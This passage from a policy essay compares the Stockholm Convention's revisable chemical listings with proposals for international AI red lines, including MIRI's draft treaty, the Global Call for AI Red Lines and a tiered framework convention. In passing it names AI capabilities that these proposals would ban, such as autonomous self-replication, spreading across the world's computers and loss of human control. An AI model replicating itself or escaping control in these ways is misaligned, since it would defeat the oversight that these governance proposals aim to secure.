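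Comparing countries that accepted a listing with those that refused it would not settle how much the treaty achieved. The European Union restricted HBCD under its own laws while opting out of the listing, and wind and water carry listed chemicals between countries whether or not they have accepted a ban.

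## Proposals for revisable AI lists and how well the chemical procedure fits them

Several groups have proposed international rules on dangerous AI that governments could update as the technology changes. None of the main proposals names the Stockholm Convention as its model, so they can't be cited as endorsing the comparison. Whether the convention is a good model depends on how well its procedure for listing chemicals would work for AI.

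### Which treaties the AI proposals cite

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* comes closest to asking for a capability list. Two campaigning groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched this appeal at the United Nations in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. It calls for "a clear list of prohibitions", a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee both. Its examples include bans on uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and bans on capabilities, such as self-replication without human authorisation. It cites as precedents the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the ban on landmines, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The organisers have also suggested studying how the Montreal Protocol gained such wide agreement,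 but they don't mention the Stockholm Convention in either place.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has written a full treaty text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its notes cite precedents for nearly every article, mostly from arms control, but never mention the Stockholm Convention. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from a Canadian think tank, does not mention it either, and names nuclear energy, climate change, aviation and finance as partial models.

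AI proposals in the wider literature also seem to cite the Stockholm Convention explicitly only rarely, if ever, though the literature is large enough that a few citations could have gone unnoticed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the precedents that scholars use for AI institutions, including the civil aviation organisation, the climate science panel, the CERN physics laboratory and various arms control agreements. The Stockholm Convention serves as a model for other environmental treaties, and IISD has described a United Nations online course that teaches it as an example of a flexible treaty.

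AI proposals cite the Chemical Weapons Convention rather than the Stockholm Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) includes the weapons convention's annex of chemicals among its references. MIRI's notes point out that this convention makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments, and suggest that an AI treaty could do the same. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisation that runs the convention has begun a list of ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons.

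Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, complain that proposals for AI institutions often rest on "light and unreflexive analogies" and skip the details of treaty design. They worry that governments may copy an institution that doesn't suit the problem. Their warning applies to the Stockholm Convention as much as to the nuclear treaties, because governments that can revise a list of chemicals may not be able to review AI capabilities in the same way.

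### How the proposals would keep their rules current

The simplest revisable list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* offers a "non-exhaustive list", beginning with autonomous replication or improvement, and promises to build on it at later meetings. The list binds nobody, so the scientists can add an entry whenever they agree on one.

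The organisers of the Global Call want binding rules, with a way to update the technical definition of each red line as the science develops. They point to the European Union, where officials can revise a code of practice and guidelines more easily than the AI Act itself. They have not settled who would make the updates internationally or by what vote.

MIRI's draft is much more specific about voting, but it restricts computing power and research instead of listing capabilities. States would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. They would also ban or monitor research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. A technical secretariat could propose changes to these limits and definitions, and a majority of a 15-member executive council could approve them. An amendment that changes the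 purpose of an article would require every member state to accept it, or at least not reject it.

This resembles the Stockholm Convention's division between fixed articles and changeable annexes, but MIRI's draft would give far more power to a small council. Ten members make a quorum, and a majority of those voting is enough, so six countries could in principle tighten a limit for everyone. Other countries could not opt out of the change. MIRI acknowledges that governments may not want to hand over this much authority.

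Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a structure closer to that of the Review Committee and the Conference of the Parties. A scientific commission would assess the risk of different types of AI model and keep those assessments up to date, while a political council would decide how much risk to accept. Models would fall into four tiers. Those in the lowest tier would need no international rules, those in the second would need a licence, and those in the third could exist only in a joint international laboratory. Nobody could develop a model in the highest tier until adequate safety measures existed.

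The Conference votes on every chemical, whereas the council would set the tiers in advance and let the scientists assess each model. That could save years, since a new model wouldn't need a new political decision. It would also put the scientists under heavy pressure, because moving a model up one tier could shut down a company's main product.

Villalobos and Maas make a more general case for flexible treaties. They favour a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad duties and then negotiate detailed agreements, called protocols. Governments don't yet know what AI will be able to do or which rules will work, and a hastily written detailed treaty could keep bad rules in force for decades. Broad duties might also keep the United States and China in one system when they cannot yet agree on the details.

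But the detailed rules can take a long time to follow. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after its parent climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. A state can also join the vague convention and then refuse the protocols. Villalobos and Maas therefore want a hybrid, with specific prohibitions from the start wherever states already agree. The Stockholm Convention is flexible in a different way. Most Parties are bound by a new listing unless they individually object, whereas a new protocol binds only the states that join it.

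### What an entry would identify

A capability, unlike a chemical, has no structure that anyone can look up. Two chemists may get different figures for how long PFHxS, the fluorinated chemical from fire-fighting foam, lasts, but they are measuring the same molecule. Evaluators infer a capability from a model's performance on tests, and the results depend on the tools they give the model, the wording of the prompts and the number of attempts they allow. MIRI's draft provides for repeated testing partly because someone might discover a way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better. The model could then cross a threshold long after its release without any change by its developer.

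Thresholds are also hard to set. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed AI red lines at a closed meeting in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that some wanted to ban systems that improve themselves, but participants noted that any cut-off would look arbitrary because developers already use AI to train and improve other AI. I think this objection is weaker than it sounds.

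Governments agreed on a threshold of two months for a chemical's half-life in water, although nothing special happens to the chemical at that point. An arbitrary threshold can work if everyone measures the same thing, but for AI, the measurement is harder than choosing the threshold.

Group listing would make it harder for developers to escape an AI entry by renaming a model or retraining it slightly. The PFHxS entry covers a whole family of chemicals, including members nobody has made yet. An AI entry could likewise cover any system that reaches the threshold with commonly available tools, along with every modified version of that system. But a regulator would have to test each AI system, while a chemist can often tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to a listed family.

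The entry would therefore have to specify the test as well as the capability. One option from the London meeting is an "uplift study", which compares the performance of people alone, people with an AI system's help, and the system alone. The treaty could leave the details to a technical body, much as the DDT entry relies on guidelines from the World Health Organization.

MIRI avoids the problem by regulating computing power, which inspectors can count. The notes to the draft say that MIRI would prefer limits based on capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict these before training. Chemists accept a similar substitute when they use log Kow to estimate whether a chemical will build up in fish. But the computing power needed to reach a given capability keeps falling as training methods improve. MIRI would restrict research partly to slow that decline.

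### Acting on forecasts

The Review Committee mostly works with properties that scientists have already observed, such as a chemical's half-life in soil or its residues in Arctic animals. Many listed chemicals had been on sale for decades, which gave scientists time to collect the evidence. An AI rule may have to apply before the dangerous model exists, because nobody can recall all the copies once a developer has published a model's weights. MIRI's draft accepts that people will go on using models already released.

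A company can write a threshold that covers forecasts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety policy with a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. The threshold applies if the company observes or projects two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to early 2024.

But a company applying its own rule has to convince only itself, while a treaty body would have to convince governments whose companies stood to lose money. The Review Committee could not agree on brominated dioxins when part of the evidence came from similar chemicals. Opponents would have much more to dispute in a forecast about a model that nobody has trained.

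The precautionary principle, which holds that governments need not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against a serious danger, could help. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle is relevant to AI. Under the Stockholm Convention, the Committee already may not stop a proposal merely because the science is uncertain. Cass-Beggs and colleagues go further and propose that regulators use the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. Developers would then have a reason to pay for better risk assessment, since better evidence might lead regulators to loosen the rules. Deciding which estimates are reasonable would be difficult, but without that limit a single pessimistic forecast could stop a useful model.

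Evidence from real incidents would be less contentious. The Future Society suggests using reports of AI incidents to identify and refine red lines. This would suit harms that begin on a small scale, such as fraud or manipulation, but would be of little use against a capability whose first serious misuse could be a catastrophe.

### What a four-year review would mean

One measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose time horizons on software tasks doubled every 3.6 months.

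At that rate, they would grow about tenfold in a year and roughly 10,000-fold over a four-year review, which would span about 13 doublings (48 months divided by 3.6). Judging by chlorpyrifos, four years is realistic for the chemical procedure. Even a single deferral by the Committee would add a year, enough time for a tenfold rise.

The 10,000-fold figure is not a prediction. It would take a model from eight-hour tasks to 80,000-hour tasks, or about 40 years of full-time work, and nobody could time people on tasks that long. Real progress may be slower or less steady, and progress on software tasks doesn't translate directly into skill at making a virus, for example. Still, if the length of tasks models can do doubled only a tenth as often, it would grow to about two and a half times its starting value during the review.

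Rapid AI progress would make only some parts of an entry obsolete. A ban on helping people make biological weapons would make as much sense in four years as it does now. The tests and thresholds would become outdated much sooner, because new models might all pass a test that had once separated the dangerous ones from the rest. This favors leaving the broad prohibition to the Conference and delegating the technical details to a body that meets more often.

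MIRI's proposal would delegate urgent decisions to the head of the secretariat, who could change a limit on training immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the council would have 24 hours to seek consensus before voting. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow by about a fifth in those 30 days.

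A provisional listing would be a more modest change to the chemical procedure. Controls could begin once a capability had passed screening and end automatically if the Conference failed to confirm them by a fixed date. The Stockholm Convention has no such step, so companies can usually keep selling a chemical throughout its review. Provisional controls would have to wait until after screening, because otherwise a government could suspend a foreign competitor's model simply by proposing a listing. The screening committee would also have to meet far more often than once a year.

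### Exemptions and absent powers

Safety researchers sometimes need dangerous systems to study, just as laboratories need small amounts of banned chemicals. MIRI's draft would let two-thirds of the executive council authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities judged safe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would confine the riskier permitted work to the joint laboratory. Both approaches are stricter than the DDT Register, which a government can join without anyone's approval.

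Defence would be a harder case than DDT. Health workers spray DDT in people's homes, so a large secret programme would be difficult to run, whereas a military AI system could be secret from the start. Participants at the London meeting expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough to satisfy a red line. MIRI's proposal would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive military sites but still require proof that nobody there was doing prohibited work. It is unclear whether inspectors could get that proof without seeing military secrets.

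Opt-outs could do more damage than exemptions. POPs do harm in proportion to the amount released, so a ban that covers half the world's production still prevents a good deal of pollution. Some AI harms, such as fraud, work the same way. But if one developer could release a system that spreads across the world's computers or helps someone start a pandemic, countries that accepted the ban would still be at risk from countries that hadn't.

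The Stockholm Convention's gaps matter for AI because they involve the two countries that are home to the leading AI developers. The United States has never ratified the convention, and China must opt in to each new listing. According to The Future Society, participants in London saw coordination between the two countries as a prerequisite for any universal red line on loss of control, and thought it would be hard to secure.

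An AI treaty might need fewer members than a chemical treaty. Many countries can make a pesticide, but according to MIRI's draft, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Members that controlled this supply could refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty. Villalobos and Maas suggest milder pressure, such as making access to members' markets depend on meeting the treaty's standards. Such measures would give most countries a strong reason to join, but they would work less well against the United States or China, whose cooperation the treaty would need to control the supply.

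MIRI's draft treaty goes much further and would let members sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb facilities developing superintelligence, even in countries that had not joined. A state could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips. The Stockholm Convention has nothing comparable, and its tolerance of opt-outs is one reason 186 Parties found it easy to join.
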